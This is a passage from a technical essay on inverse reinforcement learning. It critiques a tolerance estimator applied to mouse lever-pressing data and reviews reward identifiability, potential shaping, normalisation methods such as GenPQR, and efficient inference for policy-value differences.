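which is an analysis of variance (ANOVA). Some laboratories add a measure of timing. Morris-Schaffer, Merrill and colleagues (2019), in *Limited developmental neurotoxicity from neonatal inhalation exposure to diesel exhaust particles*, compared both presses per interval and *quarter-life*, which is how far into the interval a mouse has made a quarter of its presses. With 16 mice per sex and treatment over 30 sessions, they found no significant effect on either.

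Weisenthal and colleagues object that the ANOVA model is almost certainly false, partly because press counts cannot be negative. A log-linear or gamma model might fit better, but nobody knows which to choose.

Their worry about a missing estimand hardly applies here, because $b_1$, unlike the clinician's fitted $w$, does not depend on a mix of states. With two groups and one coefficient for the difference, the fitted line can pass through both group averages, so $b_1$ converges to the difference between the groups' average presses, whatever the distribution of presses.

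### From the best behaviour to a single number

Let $A^*$ be the best action. An action can be one number or a whole list, such as the presses in each five-second slice of the minute. Weisenthal and colleagues begin with a reward equal to minus the squared distance from the best action, $R(A) = -\|A - A^*\|^2$. They call this the objective reward, because it scores every mouse on the same scale. The subjective reward multiplies it by a parameter between 0 and 1:

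$$R(\theta, A) = -\theta\,\|A - A^*\|^2.$$

Exposed mice share one value of $\theta$, $\theta_E$, and controls share another, $\theta_C$. A lower $\theta$ means a higher tolerance, because distance from $A^*$ reduces the mouse's subjective reward less. For example, a mouse one unit from $A^*$ with $\theta = 1$ and a mouse two units away with $\theta = 0.25$ both have a subjective reward of −1.

To estimate $\theta$, Weisenthal and colleagues assume that any two mice have equal subjective rewards, because a mouse with the lower reward could always change what it does. This assumption determines only the ratio of $\theta_E$, for the exposed mouse, to $\theta_C$, for the control, so they also require that the two sum to 1. For example, if the exposed mouse is two units from the optimum and the control is one unit away, then $\theta_C = 4\theta_E$, which gives $\theta_E = 0.2$ and $\theta_C =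 0.8$. A $\theta_E$ of 0.5 means that both groups are equally tolerant. Below 0.5, the exposed mice are more tolerant, and Weisenthal and colleagues call the exposure toxic.

Real mice vary within each group, so no value of $\theta_E$ makes all the rewards equal. The estimator picks the value that brings them as close together as possible over all pairs of mice:

$$\Psi_n = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,\,j} \big(R_i - R_j\big)^2,$$

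where $R_i$ uses $\theta_E$ if mouse $i$ was exposed and $1-\theta_E$ if it was a control. This expression is exactly twice the sample variance of the rewards. With unlimited data, the estimator therefore returns

$$\theta_{E,0} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \operatorname{Var}\Big[\|A-A^*\|^2\,\big(\theta S + (1-\theta)(1-S)\big)\Big].$$

Weisenthal and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to this value if actions are bounded, but they do not prove that the value is anyone's tolerance.

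It is easier to see what the estimand measures after solving the minimisation, which takes a few lines of algebra. Let $m_E$ and $m_C$ be the average squared distances from $A^*$ in the two groups, $v_E$ and $v_C$ the variances of those squared distances, and $p$ the share of mice that are exposed. Then

$$\theta_{E,0} = \frac{(1-p)\big[v_C + p\,m_C(m_E+m_C)\big]}{p\,v_E + (1-p)\,v_C + p(1-p)(m_E+m_C)^2}.$$

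If mice within a group are all alike, this reduces to $m_C/(m_E+m_C)$, the controls' average squared distance divided by the sum of the two groups' averages. Otherwise it also depends on the spread within each group and the number of mice assigned to each. The table gives some invented cases.

| Exposed: mean (SD) of squared distance | Controls: mean (SD) | Share exposed | $\theta_{E,0}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
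| 4 (4) | 4 (4) | one half | 0.50 |
| 4 (4) | 4 (4) | two thirds | 0.41 |
| 8 (0) | 4 (0) | one half | 0.33 |
| 8 (8) | 4 (4) | one half | 0.26 |
| 4 (5) | 5 (1) | one half | 0.35 |

In the second row the exposure does nothing, yet the estimand is 0.41 and the chemical looks toxic, only because there are more exposed mice than controls. Equal group sizes remove that problem but do not help in the last row, where the exposed mice are closer to the optimum on average but look more tolerant because their distances vary more. In both cases a lower $\theta_E$ reduces the total variance by giving less weight to the group that contributes more of it.

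Using the share $m_C/(m_E+m_C)$ directly would avoid both errors. Weisenthal and colleagues consider subtracting one average distance from the other, but they reject the result because it depends on the scale of the actions. The share does not depend on the scale and always lies between 0 and 1.

The answer also depends on how distance is measured. In the example with mice at two units and one unit, squared distances give $\theta_E = 0.2$, while plain distances would give 0.33. Weisenthal and colleagues accept this and regard each figure as correct for its own kind of distance. They concede that the size of $\theta$ has no intrinsic meaning, though in discussing their simulation they call it meaningful.

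### The simulation and the mouse result

The simulation consists of 2,000 artificial datasets of 50 mice each. Activity follows a gamma distribution whose shape is itself random, and exposed mice are more active on average. The new estimate fell below 0.5, indicating harm, in 73.85 per cent of datasets, while the ordinary regression coefficient was above zero in 74.15 per cent. The regression therefore indicated the expected direction in six more datasets than the new estimate did, despite assuming the wrong distribution.

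Those percentages are strangely low. If each mouse had its own random shape, the regression should get the sign right in well over 90 per cent of datasets. A figure near 74 per cent is about what we would expect if the simulation drew each group's shape once for the whole dataset. In that case, the exposure actually lowered activity in about a quarter of the datasets, and the percentages are a poor measure of how often either method was right. The published formula also makes the shape for controls negative about one time in six, but the shape of a gamma distribution must be positive.

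For the real mice, Weisenthal and colleagues recorded presses in twelve five-second bins and averaged each mouse's counts over 25 sessions. They took the optimum to be one press in the first bin and none in the others, since the press that earns a pellet also starts the next interval. Because mice can't time the interval exactly, the researchers made early presses count for more by multiplying each bin's departure from the optimum by the time left in the interval before squaring it. The multipliers run from 57.5 in the first bin to 2.5 in the last, so one surplus press between 5 and 10 seconds counts as much as 21 surplus presses in the final five seconds.

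The estimate was $\theta_E = 0.435$, so the iron-exposed mice counted as more tolerant. The ANOVA gave a coefficient of 4.16 extra presses per bin. Weisenthal and colleagues note that the two groups' average subjective rewards are nearly equal at 0.435. This means that the exposed mice's average weighted squared distance was about 30 per cent larger than the controls', which describes the data well without referring to rewards.

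It is unknown whether the difference could be due to chance, because the paper gives no standard error, confidence interval or test for $\theta_E$. Its only theorem about rates concerns the objective function, and the theorem's claim that $\sqrt{n}\,\Psi_n$ stays bounded cannot be right unless the rewards have zero variance. It would be easy to run a bootstrap by resampling whole mice within each group and recomputing the estimate many times. Weisenthal and colleagues do not report how many mice they analysed. If there were 24 in each group, as there would be with both sexes from Eckard and colleagues' study, 0.435 would be at least two standard errors from 0.5 only if the standard deviation of the squared distances were below roughly 45 per cent of their mean, and squared distances often vary more than that.

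The units are also unclear. Weisenthal and colleagues define each entry as the number of presses in a bin during a session, and a session can contain 30 intervals, but their optimum has one press in total. If the entries are session totals, a mouse that pressed exactly once per interval would have about 30 presses in its first bin and would score as far from optimal. If the entries are averages per interval, the ANOVA coefficient implies about 50 extra presses a minute, which is hard to believe.

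A single $\theta_E$ also hides differences that the original experimenters thought important. Eckard and colleagues found that, among mice exposed to iron alone, males pressed more and paused longer after a pellet, whereas females only paused longer. Under these weights, pausing longer brings a mouse closer to the optimum and pressing more takes it further away, so the two effects in males partly cancel in $\theta_E$.

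### The behavioural model that remains

Weisenthal and colleagues assume that every mouse maximises its subjective reward, $-\theta\|A-A^*\|^2$. This function peaks at $A^*$ for every positive $\theta$, because multiplying a function by a positive number does not move its peak. A mouse with $\theta = 0.01$ would therefore behave exactly like one with $\theta = 0.99$, and both would always choose $A^*$. A mouse with $\theta = 0$ is indifferent and might do anything. Under this assumption, no record of behaviour could be used to estimate a tolerance between 0 and 1.

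The argument for equal rewards fails for the same reason. A mouse with a lower reward than its neighbour could change its behaviour, but so could the neighbour if its own reward is below zero. If they all keep improving, they end up at $A^*$. Their rewards are then equal whatever $\theta$ is, so the estimator has nothing to minimise.

Other rules would make the rewards equal while the mice are still imperfect. Suppose each mouse stops improving once its subjective loss falls to some level $c$. Then $\theta\|A-A^*\|^2 = c$, and mice with a lower $\theta$ stop further from the optimum. This gives "tolerance" a natural meaning, provided $c$ is the same for every mouse.

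A softmax rule can also provide the connection. If $A$ is a single number and a mouse chooses it with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, its actions follow a normal distribution around $A^*$ with variance $1/(2\beta\theta)$. The average squared distance times $\theta$ is then $1/(2\beta)$, so the two groups have equal average rewards if they have the same $\beta$. Even then, with half the mice exposed and a true $\theta_E$ of 0.2, the estimator converges to 0.097, because the exposed mice's distances vary more as well as being larger on average. The simple share $m_C/(m_E+m_C)$ would converge to 0.2.

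Either rule is a behavioural model, and the softmax rule specifies the whole policy, which the method was meant to avoid doing. The softmax rule also cannot separate tolerance from skill, because behaviour depends only on the product $\beta\theta$. For example, the two clinicians both put a weight of 0.5 on side effects, but one errs on 10 per cent of patients and the other on 20 per cent. If distance from the optimum is the error rate, the squared distances are 0.01 and 0.04. The more error-prone clinician gets a $\theta$ of 0.2 and her colleague gets 0.8, although they want the same thing.

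The assumed family of rewards is also narrow. Every reward in it peaks at the experimenter's $A^*$, and mice can differ only in how steeply their reward falls away from that peak. Yet pressing once a minute is best only for a mouse that wants pellets and dislikes effort. A mouse that doesn't mind the effort of pressing loses nothing by pressing constantly, and it gets each pellet as early as possible. It is behaving optimally for its own reward but would still score as highly tolerant. Morris-Schaffer and colleagues list low motivation and low activity among the mechanisms that could reduce press rates, and neither is an attitude to the experimenter's optimum. The squared distance also ignores direction, so a listless mouse that presses too rarely can get the same score as a hyperactive mouse that presses too often.

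The reward also does not account for a mouse that has not yet learned the schedule. The 25 sessions include early ones, when the mice were still learning and sometimes skipped intervals. A mouse that minds every wasted press but learns slowly would therefore look tolerant of them. Weisenthal and colleagues suggest discarding early sessions or tracking $\theta$ from session to session. Both would help, but they would not show what a trained mouse wants.

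Unlike the ANOVA, the method does not assume a normal distribution or a common variance, and it can use the whole pattern of presses instead of an average. But it requires an optimum, a weighted measure of distance, a reward family, equal subjective rewards and a normalisation, none of which are needed to compare average presses. The assumptions about reward cannot be tested on press records alone. If the mouse pursues something other than the assumed reward or does not know the schedule, $\theta_E$ still compares how far two groups were from a pattern that the experimenter chose.

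### Tolerance as a description

The earlier *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) also measures an agent's departures from a standard that the investigator sets. It makes a more modest claim for parameters of this kind, presenting them as an interpretation of the behaviour, not as a fact about the agent's mind.

Their definition has two parts. Let $\phi$ be a behaviour, meaning a probability for every possible sequence of observations and actions. The parameters divide into $\theta_{\text{norm}}$, which the investigator fixes, and $\theta_{\text{desc}}$, which the data must supply. A *planner* $F$ turns parameters into a behaviour. An *inverse planner* $G$ takes the observed behaviour and returns the $\theta_{\text{desc}}$ whose predicted behaviour is closest to it. An inverse decision model applies one after the other:

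$$\phi_{\text{imit}} = F_{\theta_{\text{norm}}}\big(G_{\theta_{\text{norm}}}(\phi_{\text{demo}})\big).$$

They call this a *projection* of the observed behaviour onto the set of behaviours that the planner can produce, and it exists whatever the observed behaviour is. In their worked version, $G$ is based on the likelihood of the recorded actions, so the pseudo-true parameter is in effect their declared target. They write that they make no assumptions about the agent and claim only that it behaves "as if" the parameters governed it.

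The planner in that version maximises expected reward minus three penalties:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \alpha\, I_{\text{action}} - \beta\, I_{\text{model}} - \eta\, I_{\text{belief}}.$$

Each $I$ is an average Kullback-Leibler divergence. $I_{\text{action}}$ measures how far the agent's choices depart from a default, such as clinical guidelines. $I_{\text{model}}$ measures how far its model of the world departs from a neutral one, and $I_{\text{belief}}$ measures how much surprise it experiences when it updates its beliefs. Jarrett and colleagues interpret $1/\alpha$ as flexibility, $1/\beta$ as optimism and $1/\eta$ as adaptivity, or tolerance for surprise.

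A simulated diagnosis problem shows the reason for fixing the reward. Half the patients are ill, and each test is right 70 per cent of the time. Each test lowers the reward by 1, a correct diagnosis raises it by 10 and a wrong one lowers it by 36. A neutral agent diagnoses illness after three positive tests, when the chance of illness is about 93 per cent. Two biased agents diagnose it after two, when the chance is about 84 per cent. One overreacts to each result, while the other reads the results correctly but needs less evidence to stop.

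Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that both agents are rational. It estimates the ratio of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis to the gain from a right one at 2.70 for the agent that overreacts and 2.60 for the other, while the true ratio is 3.60. An analyst would conclude that both agents care too little about misdiagnosis, and could not tell them apart. With the reward fixed at its true value, $\beta$ and $\eta$ distinguish the two agents. The test is an easy one, because the same planner generated the data and fitted them.

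Jarrett and colleagues then study when doctors order brain scans for suspected Alzheimer's disease, using six-monthly records of 1,626 selected patients. They set the cost of a scan at 1 and the value of reaching more than 90 per cent certainty at 2.5. The fitted $\beta$ was 3.86 for all patients, 602 for carriers of the genetic risk factor ApoE4, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. Because optimism is $1/\beta$, they conclude that clinicians are significantly less optimistic when diagnosing the last three groups, and least optimistic with patients over 75. But their simulations use $\beta = 1{,}000$ to represent a neutral agent. The three subgroup values therefore all imply roughly neutral beliefs, so ranking them means little.

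Calling the result optimism also depends on assuming that doctors value certainty at 2.5. If they value it more or less than that, the fitted parameters will compensate, and a disagreement about how much a scan is worth may look like a biased belief. The projection is still calculated correctly relative to the chosen standard. Comparing subgroups carries the same risk as comparing the two clinics, because the subgroups may also have different mixes of patients.

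Jarrett and colleagues insist on checking that the projected behaviour resembles the observed behaviour. Their model had a calibration error of 0.16, against 0.17 to 0.24 for five alternatives, and a precision-recall score of 0.77, against 0.78 to 0.81. It predicts scans about as well as the others, so its parameters summarise the behaviour without much loss. But models with quite different parameters predict nearly as well, so we cannot conclude from the fit that the doctors depart from the standard because they are optimistic. Weisenthal and colleagues cannot even run this check on their $\theta$, because their reward, combined with their assumption that mice maximise it, predicts perfect behaviour for every positive $\theta$.

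## Which parts of a reward does behaviour determine?

An analyst with exactly the right behavioural model still cannot recover the whole reward. Suppose an agent follows the softmax model in its maximum causal entropy form, and the analyst knows the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the agent's policy. Many different rewards would produce that policy. Some differ only in ways that never affect behaviour, but others would lead to different behaviour if circumstances changed.

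### Rewards that produce the same policy

Take a reward $r$ and any function $c$ of the state, and build a new reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s') \mid s,a].$$

The new reward adds $c(s)$ in each state and subtracts an amount that depends on where the agent goes next. On average, the amount subtracted for entering a state cancels the amount added there. Over the whole sequence, only $c(s_0)$ is left, which depends on where the agent started, not on what it does.

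The Bellman equation confirms this. Let $V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha}$ be the value of a state under $r$. If $c$ is added to both $Q_{\text{soft}}$ and $V_{\text{soft}}$, they solve the equation for $\tilde r$:

$$\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{soft}}(s') + c(s')] = Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) + c(s).$$

Every action in state $s$ gains the same amount, and the softmax formula depends only on differences between actions, so the policy stays the same. Researchers call this *potential shaping*. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999 as a way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour.

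Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that no other rewards give the same policy. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V_{\text{soft}}(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{soft}}(s') \mid s,a].$$

The policy determines the first term but not $V_{\text{soft}}$. If we replace $V_{\text{soft}}$ with any function, the formula gives a reward that produces $\pi$ and has that function as its value. Two rewards with the same policy therefore differ by potential shaping, where $c$ is the difference between their values.

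We can get the same answer by counting. Suppose we sort Zurcher's mileages into 100 bands. His reward then consists of 200 numbers, one for each action in each band. His policy has only 100 independent numbers, because the probabilities of replacing and keeping an engine add up to 1 in each band. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each band.

### A break-even investment

A small example shows what the undetermined part can hide. In state A, an agent can stay or move to state B. It also has two actions in B, but both keep it there, so the entropy bonus favours neither state. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$.

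Under the *zero reward*, nothing pays or costs anything, and the agent moves with probability one half in each period. Under the *investment reward*, moving costs 9 and each period in B pays 1. Potential shaping with $c(A) = 0$ and $c(B) = 10$ turns the zero reward into the investment reward:

- staying in A pays $0 - 0.9 \times 0 = 0$
- moving pays $0 - 0.9 \times 10 = -9$
- a period in B pays $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$.

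The income from B starts one period after the move and is worth $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ today, which exactly covers the cost. So the agent with the investment reward also moves half the time. No amount of data from this environment could show whether the agent cares about nothing or has the investment reward.

Now let $\gamma = 0.5$. The same income is worth only 1, and moving loses 8. The table gives the chance that the agent tries to move in a given period.

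| Environment | Zero reward | Investment reward |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.9$ | 50% | 50% |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 50% | 0.07% |
| $\gamma = 0.9$, but half of all moves fail | 50% | 12% |

To predict how the agent would behave if it became less patient, an analyst has to choose between these rewards, but cannot do so from the original data. Rawat and Rust warn more generally that rewards which fit equally well under one set of transition probabilities can predict different behaviour under another, as the last row illustrates.

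The 12 per cent figure is based on the agent losing 9 for every attempt. If it loses 9 only when it arrives in B, it tries to move half the time, just as under the zero reward. Every attempt succeeds in the original environment, so both kinds of penalty produce the same data there. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to depend on the state the agent reaches, and find ambiguity that Cao and colleagues' analysis does not capture. Within one environment, only the average reward over possible next states affects behaviour. Across environments, shaping for a given discount factor does not change behaviour if the penalty depends on the state actually reached, but it can if the analyst has averaged the penalty using the old transition probabilities and attached the result to the action.

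None of this affects a comparison of two policies in the original environment, because shaping adds the same $c(s_0)$ to the value of both.

### Scale and noise

Behaviour does not determine the scale of the reward either, which is why we could not separate a mouse's tolerance from its skill using the softmax rule. If we double every reward and also double $\alpha$, then $Q_{\text{soft}}$ doubles, so $Q_{\text{soft}}/\alpha$ and the policy stay the same. The data therefore determine at most $r/\alpha$.

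The regression model of the clinician could estimate both the noise coefficient $\beta$ and the weight $w$ only because its formula for the gain from treating, $x - w$, sets the value of one point of severity at 1. If a point is worth $k$ and the side effects reduce the gain by $v$, the log-odds of treating are $\beta(kx - v)$, and the data determine only $\beta k$ and $\beta v$. Their ratio gives $v/k$, the weight of the side effects in points of severity, but not how much the clinician cares about severity or side effects on their own.

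Van der Laan and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, point out that an unknown scale does not change the sign or order of reward differences, or which policies are better. But any claim about absolute size needs outside information, which can come from prices. If an engine costs 10 units in the fitted model and 8,000 dollars on the invoice, one unit is 800 dollars. An analyst comparing two people usually has nothing like an invoice and has to assume that both people's choices are equally noisy.

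### Every policy has a reward that fits it

Cao and colleagues' formula holds for any value function, including one that is zero in every state. This choice gives

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

This is easy to check with $\alpha = 1$. If the value of every state is zero, then $Q_{\text{soft}} = \log \pi$. The exponentials of $\log \pi$ are the action probabilities, which sum to 1, so the value of every state is $\log 1 = 0$, as assumed. The softmax formula then returns $\pi$.

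This works for every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability, whatever produced it. For example, a computer might replace a bus engine at random in one month out of 100. A softmax manager with a reward of $\log 0.01 = -4.61$ for replacing and $\log 0.99 = -0.01$ for keeping would replace engines exactly as often, even though the computer has no preference between the two. The softmax model also perfectly fits the clinician with a constant error rate if the gain from treating is $-2.2$, $2.2$ and $2.2$ at the three severities, although she isn't a softmax agent.

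A good fit is no evidence for the behavioural model when the reward is unrestricted. Accurate predictions of new records from the same environment are no evidence either, because they show only that the analyst has estimated the policy well.

How well a model fits behaviour becomes informative when the analyst restricts the reward. With the gain from treating set to $x - w$, the softmax model could not match the clinician's records. Either she doesn't choose by softmax or the gain doesn't rise linearly with severity, but the poor fit doesn't show which.

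### Normalisations

To report a single reward, the analyst can add one restriction for each state. Usually the analyst chooses an *anchor action* and sets its reward in every state to zero or another known value. Van der Laan and colleagues cite Rust's engine-replacement model as a classic example of setting it to zero.

Replacement is a sensible anchor for Zurcher because a new engine costs much the same whatever the mileage of the old one. If the true reward for replacing is $-8{,}000$ dollars in every state, setting it to zero adds 8,000 to every reward in the model, which doesn't change behaviour in any environment. But if badly worn engines sold for less as scrap, the true reward for replacing would fall with mileage. The analyst would still set it to zero everywhere, so the estimated running costs would wrongly include the effect of scrap value.

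The two-state example shows that a wrong anchor can lead to a badly wrong reward. Suppose the investment reward is the true one, and the analyst sets the reward for staying put to zero. This is right in A but wrong in B, where the reward for staying is 1. The only reward that fits both this assumption and the policy is zero everywhere, so the analyst would report that the agent cares about nothing. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" because a model with a wrong anchor fits the policy perfectly but can still predict the wrong response to a change.

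Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor to what they call a *statewise affine normalisation*. The analyst chooses a reference distribution over actions, $\mu(a \mid s)$, and a target $g(s)$, and requires

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s) \quad \text{in every state.}$$

If $\mu$ puts all its weight on one action, this is an anchor, and the anchor can differ from state to state. If $\mu$ is uniform and $g$ is zero, the rewards in each state must average to zero. The target $g$ can also come from data, such as a separate set of records that lists states and outcomes, but not actions, for patients treated under the same policy. If the outcomes measure the reward itself, their average in each state supplies $g$, with $\mu$ equal to the policy. That assumption is doubtful when the reward is supposed to be what a clinician privately values.

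An analyst without a natural anchor can use a mathematical criterion to choose a reward. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use least squares to select one reward from the equivalence class. They note that this does not remove the ambiguity.

### From the log policy to a normalised reward

Once the analyst has chosen $\mu$ and $g$, finding the reward is surprisingly simple. Set $\alpha = 1$. Every reward that fits has the form $\log \pi + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$, so only $c$ is unknown. Averaging over $\mu$ and setting the result equal to $g$ gives

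$$c(s) = g(s) - \sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[c(s') \mid s].$$

This is a Bellman equation for the value of following $\mu$. It is linear because $\mu$ is fixed, and it has exactly one bounded solution. GenPQR (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward), a method by van der Laan and colleagues, solves an equivalent equation in three steps.

1. Estimate the policy and take its logarithm.
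2. Treat $\log \pi - g$ as if it were the reward, and find the value of taking action $a$ now and following $\mu$ afterwards:
$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')\Big].$$
3. Subtract the average over $\mu$ and add the target:
$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, Q(s,a') + g(s).$$

In the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the log policy is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ for every action. If staying put is the anchor and $g = 0$ in both states, every entry of $Q$ is $-0.69/0.1 = -6.93$, and the subtraction leaves a reward of zero everywhere. If the analyst then learns that the reward for staying in B is 1 and sets $g(B) = 1$, $Q$ in B becomes $-1.69/0.1 = -16.93$, and $Q$ for moving out of A becomes $-0.69 - 0.9 \times 16.93 = -15.93$. Subtracting the $-6.93$ for staying in A gives a reward of $-9$ for moving, which is correct.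 The log policy is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from $g$.

With real data, the analyst can do the first step by training an ordinary classifier to predict the action from the state. For the second, the analyst can start with $Q = 0$, compute the right-hand side of the equation for each record, regress the results on state and action, and repeat with the fitted $Q$. Small errors in the probability of a rare action cause large errors in the log policy, because the logarithm is steep near zero. Estimating a probability of 0.001 as 0.002 shifts the log policy by 0.69, as much as estimating 0.4 as 0.8.

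DeepPQR, an earlier method by Sinong Geng and colleagues, works only with a fixed anchor action. It estimates the anchor's $Q$-function from the records in which the agent took that action, so it has little data when the agent rarely takes it. GenPQR can use all the records. Van der Laan and colleagues compared the two on simulated agents with five actions, giving both methods the same estimated policy and averaging over 100 runs.

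| Simulated trajectories | Records of the anchor action | DeepPQR, mean squared error | GenPQR, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is large when few records show the anchor, but small when many do. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 actions, only about 800 records showed the anchor, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. In a test with 20 actions, separate outcome data from 5,000 trajectories cut GenPQR's error from 0.443 to 0.210. DeepPQR's error was 2.253.

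In another comparison, with 1,000 trajectories, predictive accuracy was a poor guide to how well an estimate recovered the reward. Four of the estimates used the same fitted policy, so their scores for predicting new actions were identical. Their errors in the reward were 0.63 for GenPQR, 0.79 for DeepPQR, 2.17 for a reward that depends only on the state, and 3.40 for the log policy. The state-only reward had essentially no correlation with the true one.

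The simulated agents were softmax and the anchor's reward was zero, so the experiments test how well each method estimates the normalised reward from limited data. They can't show that a real agent meets either condition.

### Observing the agent in several environments

An analyst can sometimes replace the normalisation with more evidence. If the analyst can also observe the agent in the two-state example at $\gamma = 0.5$, the zero reward and the investment reward are easy to tell apart, because the zero reward predicts a move in half of all periods and the investment reward predicts a move in about one period in 1,500.

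Cao and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose two softmax agents have the same reward and the same known $\alpha$, but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of an unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal for every state and action gives a system of linear equations in the two value functions. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward fits both agents, up to an added constant.

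Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the matrices of transition probabilities under action $a$ in the two environments. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the shared reward is identified up to a constant if and only if

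$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

The condition requires a rank of $2n - 1$. There are $2n$ unknown values, $n$ for each environment, and the required rank is one less because the reward is determined only up to an added constant. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required.

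A second environment also makes the softmax model testable without restricting the reward. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 equations but only 199 numbers to determine, which leaves 301 equations to test the model. With 100 states and Zurcher's two actions, only one equation is left. If the equations agree, this is evidence for the softmax model together with the assumption that the agents share a reward and a noise level.

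Some rewards remain ambiguous however many environments we observe the agent in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems in which part of the state is unaffected by the agent or by the rest of the state. Zurcher cannot affect the price of fuel, so if he simply enjoyed months when it was cheap, we could never infer this from his decisions.

Predicting an agent's behaviour in a new environment doesn't always require fully identifying its reward, however. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm that invests under random productivity shocks. The firm's behaviour at shock sizes of 0.02 and 0.04 didn't identify its reward, because identification requires a rank of 799 and they found a rank of 552. But every reward that fitted this behaviour predicted the same behaviour at a shock size of 0.6. This happens whenever observing the agent in the new environment would add no information about the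 reward. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, behaviour in the two original environments identified it exactly.

These results are harder to use on people. Small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward if the environments are too similar, and the observer has to know the discount factors. It is also hard to find two people who want the same things but differ in patience. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent as its environment changes. If a bus company doubled its buses' monthly mileage, Zurcher would face new transition probabilities, but his monthly running costs would probably rise too, and the theorems require the reward to stay the same.

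## What does flexible inverse reinforcement learning estimate when the agent is not softmax?

An analyst who can observe an agent in only one environment does not always need to recover the whole reward. For example, a hospital may only want to know whether a new guideline would serve its clinicians' own aims better than their present habits do. That depends on the difference in value between the two policies, which a softmax agent's behaviour determines even though it leaves the reward ambiguous.

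In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Lars van der Laan, Aurélien Bibaut and Nathan Kallus show how to estimate functionals of a reward and put confidence intervals around them. A functional is a rule that turns a function into a number, as an average does. Their method lets the policy, the reward and the transition probabilities take almost any form, but it still assumes that the softmax model links the reward to the policy.

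### Asking for less than the whole reward

Potential shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so any reward that fits the behaviour gives the right difference between two policies. The most convenient choice is the log policy. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus prove that for a softmax agent with true reward $r$ and policy $\pi$, and for any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

$$V_{\log \pi}(\pi_1) - V_{\log \pi}(\pi_2) = V_{r}(\pi_1) - V_{r}(\pi_2).$$

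In the break-even investment example, the log policy gives a reward of −0.69 in every period, whatever the agent does. At $\gamma = 0.9$, moving at once and never moving are therefore both worth −6.93, so the difference between them is zero, as it is under the investment reward. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the difference is still zero under the log policy but −8 under the investment reward. The theorem covers only comparisons that keep the agent's own discount factor and transition probabilities.

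A second kind of target accounts for the agent's response to a change, such as clinicians choosing again from the remaining treatments after a hospital withdraws one. Shaping does not affect a softmax agent's new choices either, so the log policy is enough to calculate both the new behaviour and the change in value.

The third kind is a coefficient, such as the replacement cost in Rust's model of bus engines, and it does require a normalisation. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus define the coefficient as the slope of the best-fitting line through the normalised reward, so it has a meaning even if the reward is not linear.

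### Why plugging in a good classifier is not enough

All these targets depend on what statisticians call *nuisance functions*, which the analyst needs only to compute the target. An example is the probability of treatment for each kind of patient. The obvious approach is to estimate these functions by machine learning and plug the estimates into the target's formula.

Machine-learning methods smooth their estimates. For example, a classifier pulls its estimate for an unusual patient towards those for similar patients, which makes each prediction less noisy but slightly biased. These biases may not cancel when the analyst averages over patients. *Demystifying statistical learning based on efficient influence functions* (2021), a tutorial, says that the resulting bias is generally poorly understood because it depends on the complicated behaviour of the learning method.

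A one-step decision shows how to correct the plug-in estimate. With the log policy as the reward, the value of treating everyone minus the value of treating nobody is the average log-odds of treatment. Suppose the clinician treats 90 per cent of a group of patients, but a classifier has smoothed the figure to 85 per cent. The true log-odds for that group are 2.20 and the plug-in estimate is 1.73, which is 0.46 too low.

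The records contain evidence of the mistake, since the clinician treats more of these patients than the classifier predicts. Write $a = 1$ for treatment and $a = 0$ for no treatment, and let $\hat\pi(x)$ be the classifier's probability of treatment. The correction is the average over the records of

$$\frac{a - \hat\pi(x)}{\hat\pi(x)\,[1-\hat\pi(x)]}.$$

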